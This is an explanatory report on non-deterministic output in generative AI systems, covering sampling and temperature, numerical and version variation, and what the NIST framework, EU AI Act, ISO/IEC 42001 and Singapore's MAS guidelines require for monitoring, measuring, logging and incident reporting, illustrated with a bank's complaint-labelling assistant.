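# Monitoring and documenting non-deterministic behaviour in generative AI systems for risk management

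## What non-deterministic behaviour means

A system behaves non-deterministically when it gives different outputs for what its user regards as the same input. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images or program code in response to a request, can behave this way. Those that write text use a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of writing to predict which words come next. Language models often vary in their output. A user can ask a model the same question twice and get the same answer in different words, or two answers that contradict each other. Ordinary software usually returns the same output for the same input, and many methods for testing and approving software depend on that.

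Non-deterministic behaviour is a problem for risk management because organisations that follow the field's frameworks are meant to detect, measure and record behaviour that departs from what they expected. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial sector, maintains a catalogue of AI risks and controls for financial institutions and released the second version in November 2025 (FINOS, 2025). In the catalogue entry *Non-Deterministic Behaviour*, FINOS defines the term to mean that a model may answer an identical request in more than one way because of "probabilistic sampling and internal variability". One of its examples is a support assistant that gives one customer a definite answer to a billing question and another customer a conflicting one. FINOS also says that this behaviour complicates testing, because faults come and go between runs and a team cannot easily tell whether a score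 changed because of its own change to the system or because of ordinary variation.

A bank might use an AI assistant to mark each customer complaint "escalate", which sends it to a senior handler the same day, or "routine", which puts it in the ordinary queue. A customer writes that the bank has charged a fee twice and that she now cannot pay her rent. The assistant marks her complaint "escalate" on Monday, but marks it "routine" when a member of staff resubmits the same text on Tuesday.

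### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each one, it uses all the text so far, including the request, to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The random draw is called sampling, and in principle it is the only step that involves chance. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's weights stay the same after training, so the same text should always lead to the same probabilities.

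Temperature, written T, flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over all the candidate tokens, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the bank's assistant is choosing between three tokens for its label: "escalate" with a score of 2, "routine" with 1, and "refer", a word the bank never asked for, with 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Temperature 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, so the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the probabilities about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Temperature 2 halves the original scores, which brings the probabilities closer together, at about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The formula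 is undefined at temperature zero, so by convention the software always picks the token with the highest score at that setting.

At temperature 1, the assistant fails to escalate this complaint in about 33 runs out of 100. A run is one execution of the model on one input. At temperature 0.5, it fails in about 13 runs out of 100. Lowering the temperature keeps the candidates in the same order of probability but makes the model choose the most probable one more often, whether or not it is right.

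Two related settings exclude unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k limits the draw to the k most likely tokens, and top-p limits it to the smallest group whose combined probability exceeds p. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, "escalate" and "routine" have a combined probability of 0.91, so top-p excludes "refer".

Small chances of picking a less likely token add up over a long answer. If the most likely token had a 99% chance at every step, a text of 100 tokens would consist entirely of most likely tokens only about 37% of the time. Each token also becomes part of the text from which the model scores the next, so one early difference can change everything after it. This matters more for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A reasoning model would produce the label at the end of a long sampled text, so the scores of 2, 1 and 0 would themselves differ from one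 run to the next.

### Four sources of variation

Sampling is the deliberate source of non-deterministic behaviour. Joshi and colleagues distinguish this design choice from randomness that comes from the implementation. They point out that developers want sampling because always taking the most likely token tends to produce repetitive text, and because drawing several lines of reasoning and voting on the result improves answers to mathematics problems.

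For years, deployers, the organisations that use a model in their own work or products, could reduce the randomness of sampling. Providers, who develop or serve the models, have now largely removed that control from their newest ones. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has not accepted custom temperature or top-p values since its release on 3 September 2026. For the wider GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the temperature setting unless they switch reasoning off, which is possible on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values return an error. Google has ignored all three settings since Gemini 3.6 Flash and plans to reject requests that contain them in future generations;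 its *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* again tells developers to remove them. According to a January 2026 copy of DeepSeek's *The Temperature Parameter*, the Chinese provider still offered that setting, with a default of 1.0 and a recommended value of 0.0 for coding and mathematics.

Deployers can also see less than before. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra does not return log probabilities, which would have let the bank read the 0.67 and the 0.24 directly. Instead, the bank has to run the same complaint many times and count the labels.

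The second source is small numerical differences in the computation. These arise mainly because a server processes requests in batches whose size varies with demand, according to work by the company Thinking Machines Lab that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reported. The differences persist even at a temperature of zero. For its earlier models, Google Cloud described responses at that setting as "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible. *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026), a paper that measured token probabilities across several models and processors, found a significant effect on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one near 0 or 1. The bank's probabilities of 0.67 and 0.24 both fall in the range where the effect was significant.

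A deployer that calls a hosted model cannot observe these differences directly or prevent them. Some older models take a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, but Microsoft promises only a "best effort" at determinism with it, not a guarantee. A developer in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reported that OpenAI had marked the seed as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one. Organisations that run a model on their own machines have much more control over this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes open-source serving software that takes a seed for each request and gives deterministic output even at temperatures above zero.

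These numerical effects also show that the phrase "the same input" is ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues observe that if the input is the server's whole batch, including other people's requests, the server may be deterministic while each user still gets varying answers. They adopt the user's point of view, which is also sensible for risk management because the bank knows what it sent but not what else was in the batch.

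Version drift is a change in behaviour over time because the model, its settings or its serving software changed. Some model names indicate that the model may change. For example, "chat-latest" points to whichever model currently serves ChatGPT, and OpenAI moved it three times between 6 August and 24 November 2026. A provider can also change a model without changing its name. On 25 September, OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images, kept both names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Although the repair improved the models, a bank whose customers attach photographs of letters would have had a different system from the one it approved, and its baseline, the behaviour it measured at approval, would no longer have described that system. The deployer can choose a model name and read the announcements, but it cannot stop the provider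 from changing the system served under that name, and what it can see depends on what the provider discloses. Microsoft, for example, returns a system fingerprint, a code for the server configuration, with responses from some models so that customers can notice changes.

The last source, context sensitivity, is a change in behaviour caused by wording, conversation history, retrieved documents or other surrounding text. The customer might open with an apology, or the assistant might retrieve last year's complaints policy instead of this year's. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra "can also be more sensitive to information in context", so an unclear instruction in an auxiliary file may make it stop work early, and strongly recommends auditing every such file the model can access. The deployer has the most control over this source because it writes the standing instructions, selects the documents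 and can keep a copy of everything it sends, although it can't control how customers phrase their complaints. Now that the sampling settings are gone, Google also advises developers who want more determinism to write explicit rules into the system instruction.

Definitions of non-determinism differ in what they include. FINOS counts slight rephrasing as a source, although a rephrased question is strictly a different input, and its entry does not list changes to the model. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) treats sensitivity to the prompt separately. Its list of causes of non-determinism includes inconsistent reference data and chains of model calls, in which the output of one call becomes the input of the next. Separating prompt sensitivity from non-determinism is useful because they require different tests. Running an identical complaint fifty times reveals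 sampling and numerical variation, but not what happens when a customer words the complaint differently.

### Repeatable, reproducible, correct

A system is repeatable if the same input and configuration give the same output, character for character. A test result is reproducible if someone who repeats the test gets the same result within a stated margin of error. Suppose the bank's assistant labels 31% of 1,000 old complaints "escalate", and a second team repeats the test and gets 30%. With a stated margin of two percentage points, the result is reproducible, even if dozens of individual complaints changed label between the two tests.

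Joshi and colleagues use a similar scale. Its strictest level is bitwise determinism, where every run gives identical output. The next is distributional reproducibility, where the frequencies of the different outcomes stay steady, followed by semantic stability, where the wording varies but the meaning stays the same.

Other authors define these terms differently, which can mislead readers who compare published figures. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), a study of answers to questions about H5N1 bird flu, uses "repeatability" for how closely answers agree in meaning when the identical prompt is run again, and "reproducibility" for how closely they agree when the question is rephrased. Under the definitions above, the study's "reproducibility" measures context sensitivity. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 averaged 0.932 for repeatability and 0.962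 for reproducibility, so its answers agreed slightly more across rephrased questions than across identical ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, the two measures were statistically indistinguishable.

Correctness is separate from both. Suppose the bank's policy requires escalation whenever a customer cannot pay for housing. An assistant that marks the rent complaint "routine" on every run is repeatable but always wrong. If it instead marks the complaint "escalate" every time but explains the decision in different words, the decision is correct even though the output is not repeatable.

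The first of these failures is well documented. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested three language models on picking out genes that met a statistical threshold, and compared their answers with the output of DESeq2, a standard program for this kind of analysis. All three gave nearly identical answers run after run, but their agreement with DESeq2 varied widely and was sometimes zero, meaning that the model had returned either an empty list or only genes that DESeq2 had not selected. Checking the models only by repeating the question would not have revealed these errors.

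A ranking of models by stability also cannot replace a ranking by accuracy. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) examined models that read a prompt and list its parts. About one in five of the items that the models marked as copied from the prompt matched no annotation in it. More stable models tended to be more accurate, but this association did not hold when one weak model was removed. A buyer choosing between two models from the developer Mistral on stability alone would have picked the larger one, which was less accurate.

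### Why expected behaviour has to be in writing

The assistant labelled the rent complaint "escalate" on Monday and "routine" on Tuesday. Staff can record that the labels differ, but not which one departed from the intended behaviour, or whether either did, unless the bank had already decided how the assistant should label such a complaint. The bank may consider it a borderline case where either label is acceptable.

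Now suppose the bank had set three requirements before launch. The assistant must escalate any complaint in which the customer reports being unable to pay for housing, food or heating; it must do so in at least 99 of 100 runs; and it may vary the wording of its explanation freely. For risk management, expected behaviour means this kind of advance statement of what the system should do and how far it may vary. An employee could then record Tuesday's "routine" as a departure from a specific rule. Determining whether the assistant had also broken the limit of 99 in 100 would take many more than two runs. An assistant that marked the complaint "routine" every day would show no variation but would still break the escalation rule.

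Providers write such documents too. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) call a "living document outlining intended model behavior". The August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false premises and dropped guidance meant for older models. Because expectations change, as models do, a record of a departure from them needs to name the version that applied on the day. A provider's general document also cannot settle which complaints a particular bank wants sent to a senior handler, so the bank has to write that part itself.

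Organisations and researchers have proposed three ways to handle non-deterministic output. One is to keep it out of critical work, or to contain it so that no important decision depends on it alone. Another is to engineer the system so that the same input and configuration always produce exactly the same output. The third is to accept that outputs vary, measure the variation over many runs, and set in advance how much variation or failure is acceptable.

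## What risk management frameworks ask organisations to detect, measure and record

Regulators, customers and auditors already have expectations that limit an organisation's choice among these three. Four texts set out the main ones: the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the European Union's AI Act, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the guidelines that Singapore's financial regulator issued in October 2026. Under all four, organisations should monitor how a system behaves after launch, measure its performance and keep records. The texts differ a good deal in legal force, and they leave organisations to decide how often to repeat a test and how much variation to accept.

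### Who has to comply, and from when

NIST released its framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. It has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each is divided into numbered outcomes, such as Measure 2.4, that an organisation should be able to show it has achieved. Nobody enforces these outcomes directly, although a customer can write them into a contract. The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), a companion to the framework, lists suggested actions for generative AI under the same numbers. The profile's April draft, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), set out twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens. The final version replaced the draft on 26 July 2024.

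The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The framework's outcomes on reliability and monitoring do not cover those subjects. In March 2026 NIST published a separate report on monitoring, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report creates no new duties, but it documents what practitioners find difficult about the existing ones.

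The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is law, and its duties on testing, logging and monitoring cover "high-risk" systems of two kinds. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, exam marking and deciding whether a person is creditworthy. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. A system already in service when the duties take effect is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including one to track and report serious incidents.

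The bank's complaint assistant would probably not be high-risk, because Annex III does not list sorting complaints as a use, but a tool the bank built to assess loan applicants would be.

Under the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that builds its loan tool on a hosted language model is therefore both the provider and the deployer of that tool, while the company that hosts the model supplies a component. Below, "system provider" means a provider in the Act's sense.

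Harmonised standards are meant to supply much of the technical detail. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 target, and the Commission gave the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted measures to speed up the work, aiming to publish the main standards by the end of 2026.

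ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. Adoption is voluntary, but an organisation can ask an outside auditor to certify its system, and some customers want to see the certificate. Annex A lists controls, and an organisation may leave one out if it justifies the omission in writing. Certification does not bring the presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC have drafted a different quality management standard, prEN 18286, for that purpose. Rao and colleagues also cite an analysis by López-Dávila, who found that the ISO standards under review and the Act define "AI system" differently.

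The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Press reports differ on the deadline. The fullest account, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026), reports that institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) gives only the 2027 date, as does Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), which adds that institutions may phase in the changes.

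The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert assigns the 2027 date to oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 date to life cycle controls and capability. Life cycle controls are the checks on a system from development to retirement, so the expectations on testing, monitoring and reproducibility fall under the 2028 date. The confusion may come from the consultation. MAS's November 2025 draft proposed a single 12-month transition, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025).

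*From principles to practice*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the draft guidelines as non-binding. They still carry more weight than NIST's framework. Departing from MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can take it into account when it judges how risky an institution is.

| Text | Who should follow it | Force | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that chooses to | Voluntary guidance | January 2023 |
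| NIST AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile | Any organisation that chooses to | Voluntary guidance | July 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it or seek certification | Voluntary standard | December 2023 |
| EU AI Act, Annex III uses | System providers and deployers | Law | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Annex I products | System providers and deployers | Law | 2 August 2028 |
| MAS guidelines, Sections 3 and 4 | Financial institutions in Singapore | Supervisory guidelines | 7 October 2027 |
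| MAS guidelines, Sections 5 and 6 | Financial institutions in Singapore | Supervisory guidelines | By 7 October 2028 |

### Detecting unexpected behaviour

Under Measure 2.4 of NIST's framework, organisations should monitor the functionality and behaviour of an AI system and its components in production. Manage 4.1 also calls for a monitoring plan that covers how the organisation gathers input from users, responds to incidents, manages changes and takes a system out of service. The hosted model is a component of the bank's assistant, so under Measure 2.4 the bank should monitor it for changes, even though another company makes them.

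The AI Act divides this work between the system's provider and its deployer. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to a written plan. Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system in use by following the provider's instructions. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The provider uses what it learns to update the risk management process that Article 9 requires for as long as the system runs. A deployer such as a bank meets the monitoring duty if it complies with EU financial services rules on internal governance.

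A system provider that builds on someone else's model depends on that supplier for much of the information. Article 25 requires a written agreement between them on the information, technical access and other help the system provider needs. In principle, the bank could use such an agreement to get notice of changes to the model behind its loan tool. The Act does not specify how much notice the supplier must give.

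CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms will answer for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop or operate. A bank in Singapore therefore could not blame an unannounced model update for a run of misrouted complaints. The guidelines continue MAS's earlier position on monitoring. MAS had reviewed banks' practices in December 2024, and Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* lists among them checks before deployment and monitoring afterwards to ensure that AI "behaves as intended". According to MAS's announcement in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), the November 2025 draft classed testing, monitoring and change management as life cycle controls.

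ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar control, A.6.2.6, under which organisations define what the running system needs, including at least performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. According to the accompanying guidance, performance can change in use even if the system does not keep learning, because the data it receives may change.

Rao and colleagues collected evidence on whether organisations can do all this well. They first drafted a set of categories from 23 papers that either described real monitoring or helped develop methods for it. Between April and May 2025 they held three workshops, which drew about 200 outside experts from companies and universities, as well as specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They expanded the review to 87 papers by following citations and the participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks into categories and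 challenges, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers.

This method is good for identifying practitioners' concerns. It can't show how common or serious each concern is, because the counts reflect what people chose to raise and the remarks are near-verbatim notes from anonymous speakers.

The result was six categories of monitoring:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
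- **Operational:** whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure.
- **Human factors:** whether the system is transparent to people and gives them good-quality output.
- **Security:** whether it withstands attack and misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it meets laws, standards and internal rules.
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether its wider effects help people to flourish.

Labelling the same complaint differently on different days falls mainly under functionality, as do most of the relevant difficulties. Rao and colleagues list setting baselines and thresholds as a gap, meaning an area that has had too little attention. Participants asked whether anyone had set performance baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. Suppose the bank's assistant escalated 31% of complaints when it was approved and 27% last week. Without a threshold,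 the bank doesn't know whether to investigate. A threshold still wouldn't show whether the drop came from a change in the model, a change in what customers complain about, or chance.

The report describes drift detection as a barrier, or known obstacle. One reason is the shortage of labels, the correct answers against which outputs are checked. Dolin and co-authors, quoted by Rao and colleagues, observe that labels after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The bank's procedure makes this worse. Senior handlers read the complaints that the assistant escalates, so they will notice when it escalates too many. They do not read the ones it marks "routine", so they would miss an urgent complaint marked that way by mistake, such as the one from the customer who cannot pay her rent. To find those errors, the bank would have to pay someone to read a sample of routine complaints.

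Participants also said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases, and one said it was unclear what to do once monitoring finds an anomaly. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied AI 800-4, describes the right frequency of monitoring as still an open question.

### Measuring performance

Under Measure 2.5 of the NIST framework, an organisation should demonstrate that its system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results hold beyond the conditions in which the system was developed. NIST defines reliability, following an ISO technical specification, as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The assistant can meet that definition without producing identical output, provided that "as required" refers to its label and not to the wording of its explanation. NIST also expects measurements to include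 measures of uncertainty. Under Map 1.5, an organisation should determine and document its own risk tolerance, which NIST does not set.

The Generative AI Profile warns organisations not to extrapolate from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal assessments. A member of staff who tries the rent complaint twice and is satisfied has made such an assessment. The profile also attributes part of the gap between benchmark scores and performance in real use to prompt sensitivity.

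Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Providers must therefore set the pass mark before running the tests. The word "probabilistic" implies that a high-risk system may fail some of the time. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to "perform consistently" in that respect throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy figures and the metrics used in the instructions for use.

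A threshold of this kind still leaves open whether it applies to each complaint or to the average across complaints. Suppose the bank sets the pass mark at 99% and tests its assistant on 100 complaints that all deserve escalation. One version of the assistant is always right about 99 of them and always wrong about the last. Another is right about each complaint in 99 runs out of 100. If the bank runs each complaint once, the first version scores 99% and the second scores 99% on average, so both would satisfy a threshold that read only "99% accuracy". With the first version, however, one kind of customer never reaches a senior handler, however often she writes, while with the second every customer bears a small risk of an error that resubmitting the complaint would usually correct. The bank required 99 correct runs in 100 for each complaint about housing, food or heating, and only the second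 version meets that requirement.

ISO/IEC 42001 is more general. Under clause 9.1, the organisation decides what to monitor and measure, when and how, and should choose methods that give valid results. Under another control, it should specify criteria for verifying and validating its systems. An auditor can therefore check that the bank chose a method and followed it, but has little basis in the standard for saying that ten runs were too few.

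Singapore's MAS covered performance thresholds in a December 2024 review, before the new guidelines. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions* summarises the review, which also covered checks before deployment, monitoring for drift in data and models, and the use of sensitivity analysis and stress testing to examine robustness. A sensitivity analysis changes the inputs slightly and records how much the output changes, so it addresses context sensitivity but not variation between identical runs.

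Practice seems to fall short of even these general demands. Rao and colleagues report "uncertainty and variability in results from models" as a barrier across all six categories. One participant called measuring and recording uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Others said it was often unclear what to monitor and how. Morales and co-authors, whose work the team reviewed, warn that the lack of standard metrics can produce misleading measures of performance. These views come from people who work on monitoring and may well be more concerned about its neglect than others are, but the papers and the workshops support the same conclusion.

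### Recording what happened

The AI Act contains the most specific record-keeping duties. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must serve three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, supporting the provider's monitoring after launch, and helping deployers monitor the system in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These include the period of each use and the input that led to a match.

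Those purposes partly cover version drift. A "substantial modification" is a change after launch that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. If the supplier of the bank's language model replaces it, the bank has to decide whether the replacement is a substantial modification of its loan tool. A log of which model answered on which day would help the bank decide, although Article 12 does not name the model version as something to record.

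Article 19 requires system providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Technical documentation must be kept for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service.

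Six months is a short time to keep logs when a dispute concerns a system whose outputs vary. Suppose an employer uses a high-risk tool to screen job applicants, and a rejected candidate challenges the result eight months later. The employer may have lawfully deleted the log by then. It can still show how the tool was designed and how it performed in tests, because those documents are kept for ten years. It can also run the application again, but the new run may produce a different score, possibly from a different version of the model, so it would not establish what the tool originally produced. If the system were repeatable and had not changed, a rerun would settle the question.

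The phrase "under their control" also limits the duty. The bank controls the records on its own servers, such as the application it sent and the assessment it received, but the company that serves the model controls the record of how its servers processed the request.

Organisations that apply control A.6.2.8 of ISO/IEC 42001 decide at which stages of a system's life to keep event logs, but must keep them at least while the system is in use. The standard sets no retention period. ISO and IEC have also been developing a dedicated logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. NIST puts more emphasis on test documentation, and in Measure 2.1 asks organisations to record their test sets, metrics and tools. The bank needs that documentation for a second team to repeat its tests, and an event log to find out what happened to one customer.

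Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), a compliance firm's summary of MAS's draft, lists reproducibility and audit trails among the controls. In the model risk work that banks have done for decades, reproducibility usually means that another team can rebuild the model from its documentation, data and code and get the same results. A bank can't do that with a hosted language model because it has neither the training data nor the weights. It can still make its own test results reproducible, but only while the supplier keeps the same model available.

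Rao and colleagues identify "fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure" as a barrier to operational monitoring. An AI system often runs on several machines and services, each with its own log. The bank's assistant might retrieve the complaints policy from one system, call a model on another company's servers and write the label into a third system that manages cases. To reconstruct how the assistant produced Tuesday's "routine" label, the bank would have to match entries from all three logs. Rao and colleagues also cite Biswas, who says that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. Operational monitoring was one of the two categories that came up least among participants and in papers, so this problem may have received too little attention.

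Fuller logs also create a privacy risk. Workshop participants asked how to review system logs without invading users' privacy, and in the reviewed literature, Pratt and Tanjaya point out that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent. For example, the bank needs the full text of a complaint about unpaid rent to explain the label, but that text describes a customer's financial distress.

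### Reporting incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires system providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell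 the provider, and then the authorities.

A single odd output will rarely qualify as a reportable incident. If the bank's loan tool scores the same applicant low on one run and high on the next, the bank has a quality problem. It would have to report the problem if the low scores fell disproportionately on one ethnic group and so breached equality law, which it could detect only by looking across many applications. For their Annex III systems, providers already subject to equivalent reporting duties under other EU law have to report only this kind of incident, a breach of fundamental rights.

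Non-deterministic behaviour makes the causal link harder to establish. Engineers investigate faults in ordinary software by trying to reproduce them. If a fault appears in one run out of fifty, ten attempts will miss it about 82% of the time, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the system was not to blame. The Act's test of "reasonable likelihood" helps because the provider does not have to reproduce the failure before reporting.

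Article 73 also prohibits the system provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities. A bank can leave its own instructions and documents unchanged, but it cannot stop the supplier of a hosted model from updating or retiring the model during the investigation.

The Commission consulted in 2025 on draft guidance about Article 73. AFME, which represents banks and other firms in Europe's wholesale financial markets, replied on 7 November, according to a newsletter from its global alliance, GFMA (2025).

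The two voluntary texts are less demanding, and neither sets a deadline in days. Under NIST's Manage 4.3, organisations should communicate incidents and errors to the relevant people, including affected communities, and document how they tracked and recovered from each one. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on planning how to tell users about incidents.

One participant in the NIST workshops asked where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security vulnerability, and said the answer was still unclear. Agarwal and Nene, whom Rao and colleagues cite, found that each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria. Workshop participants also saw little incentive to report. In the EU, a legal duty to report by fixed deadlines should change that for high-risk systems, but only for events serious enough to fall under it. Far more often, a system departs from its written requirements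 without doing serious harm, and recording those events is left to the organisation.

### How the texts treat variable output

AI 800-4 is the only NIST text discussed here that explicitly mentions non-determinism. In it, Rao and colleagues state that AI outputs are typically non-deterministic and give this as a reason to keep monitoring after launch. The report creates no duties and has the least force of the texts discussed.

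The older NIST documents address non-determinism indirectly. The 2023 framework mentions concerns about reproducibility and the statistical uncertainty that pre-trained models can add. The Generative AI Profile uses the term confabulation for false content that a system presents confidently, and its examples include output that contradicts something the system generated earlier in the same context. That description does not cover conflicting answers given to two customers in separate conversations, as in FINOS's billing example.

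The AI Act does not use the word "non-deterministic" in its duties for high-risk systems. The phrase "probabilistic thresholds" clearly allows for variable output, but "perform consistently" can be read in two ways. A strict reading requires that the same loan application always get the same score, while a looser one requires only that the system's accuracy hold steady over time, even if individual scores vary. The looser reading fits the text better, because Article 15 refers to consistency in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and because requiring identical output would make the probabilistic thresholds largely redundant. A strict reader could argue that Article 15 also requires resilience to "inconsistencies" within the system, and that a score that depends on when the applicant applies is one. Harmonised standards could settle which reading applies.

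Other provisions assume repeatability without requiring it. Keeping logs for six months is adequate if a rerun can replace a lost record. Investigators can leave a system unchanged during an investigation if they control it. Reproducibility in the traditional banking sense requires a model that the bank can rebuild. Two sector texts instead limit which models they allow or cover. The EU's draft Annex 22 on medicines manufacturing would allow only models with repeatable output in critical uses, and the US banking guidance SR 26-2 excludes generative AI from its scope.

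None of the general frameworks prescribes how many times to run a test or how much variation to tolerate, so a system's chance of passing depends on the test a team chooses. In the earlier example, the bank's assistant had a 67% chance of escalating the rent complaint. A team that runs the complaint once and accepts the result would pass the assistant about two times in three. A team that runs it five times and requires "escalate" on every run would pass the assistant about one time in seven. Both teams could document their method and present the result as evidence of reliability under Measure 2.5.

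There is a good argument for leaving out numerical tolerances. A tolerance that suits a complaints queue would be reckless in a medical device, so a regulator that set one figure for both would get at least one wrong. Rao and colleagues found that monitoring depends heavily on the use, and Tan reports that respondents to MAS's consultation expressed "strong support" for principles proportionate to risk. Those respondents would be subject to the rules, which gives them a reason to prefer flexible ones.

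On the other side, practitioners at the NIST workshops complained of a lack of standards to monitor against, and said that metrics which differ from one use to the next prevent them from building common tools. A regulator could meet both concerns by prescribing what organisations must disclose rather than the figures themselves. An organisation would state how many times it ran each test, what it counted as a failure and how much failure it had decided to accept. Readers could then distinguish a pass based on one run from a pass based on five. According to Digital Policy Alert, MAS supplemented its principles in March 2026 with a handbook and case studies that a consortium of 24 firms helped to develop. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents, in which variation can build up over many steps.

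## The case for barring or containing variable output in critical work

One way to handle variable output is to keep generative models out of any decision where a wrong answer could do serious harm. A less drastic approach is containment, in which the model's output takes effect only if it satisfies fixed rules or a person approves it.

### Why a passed test proves less

A repeatable system that handles a test case correctly will do so every time unless someone changes the system. A correct label from the bank's assistant is weaker evidence. At temperature 1, the assistant had a 67% chance of escalating the rent complaint, and after a success the chance on the next run is still 67%. Repairs are also harder to confirm, because a pass after the repair may be luck.

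Variable output also lets people rerun a model until it gives the answer they want. For example, a model that reviews the production records of medicine batches might reject a particular faulty batch in 90% of runs. An operator under pressure to ship could submit the record ten times and would have a 65% chance of getting at least one "accept". A repeatable model that rejected the batch the first time would reject it all ten times. The manufacturer can forbid resubmission and log every run, but it then depends on staff obeying the rule.

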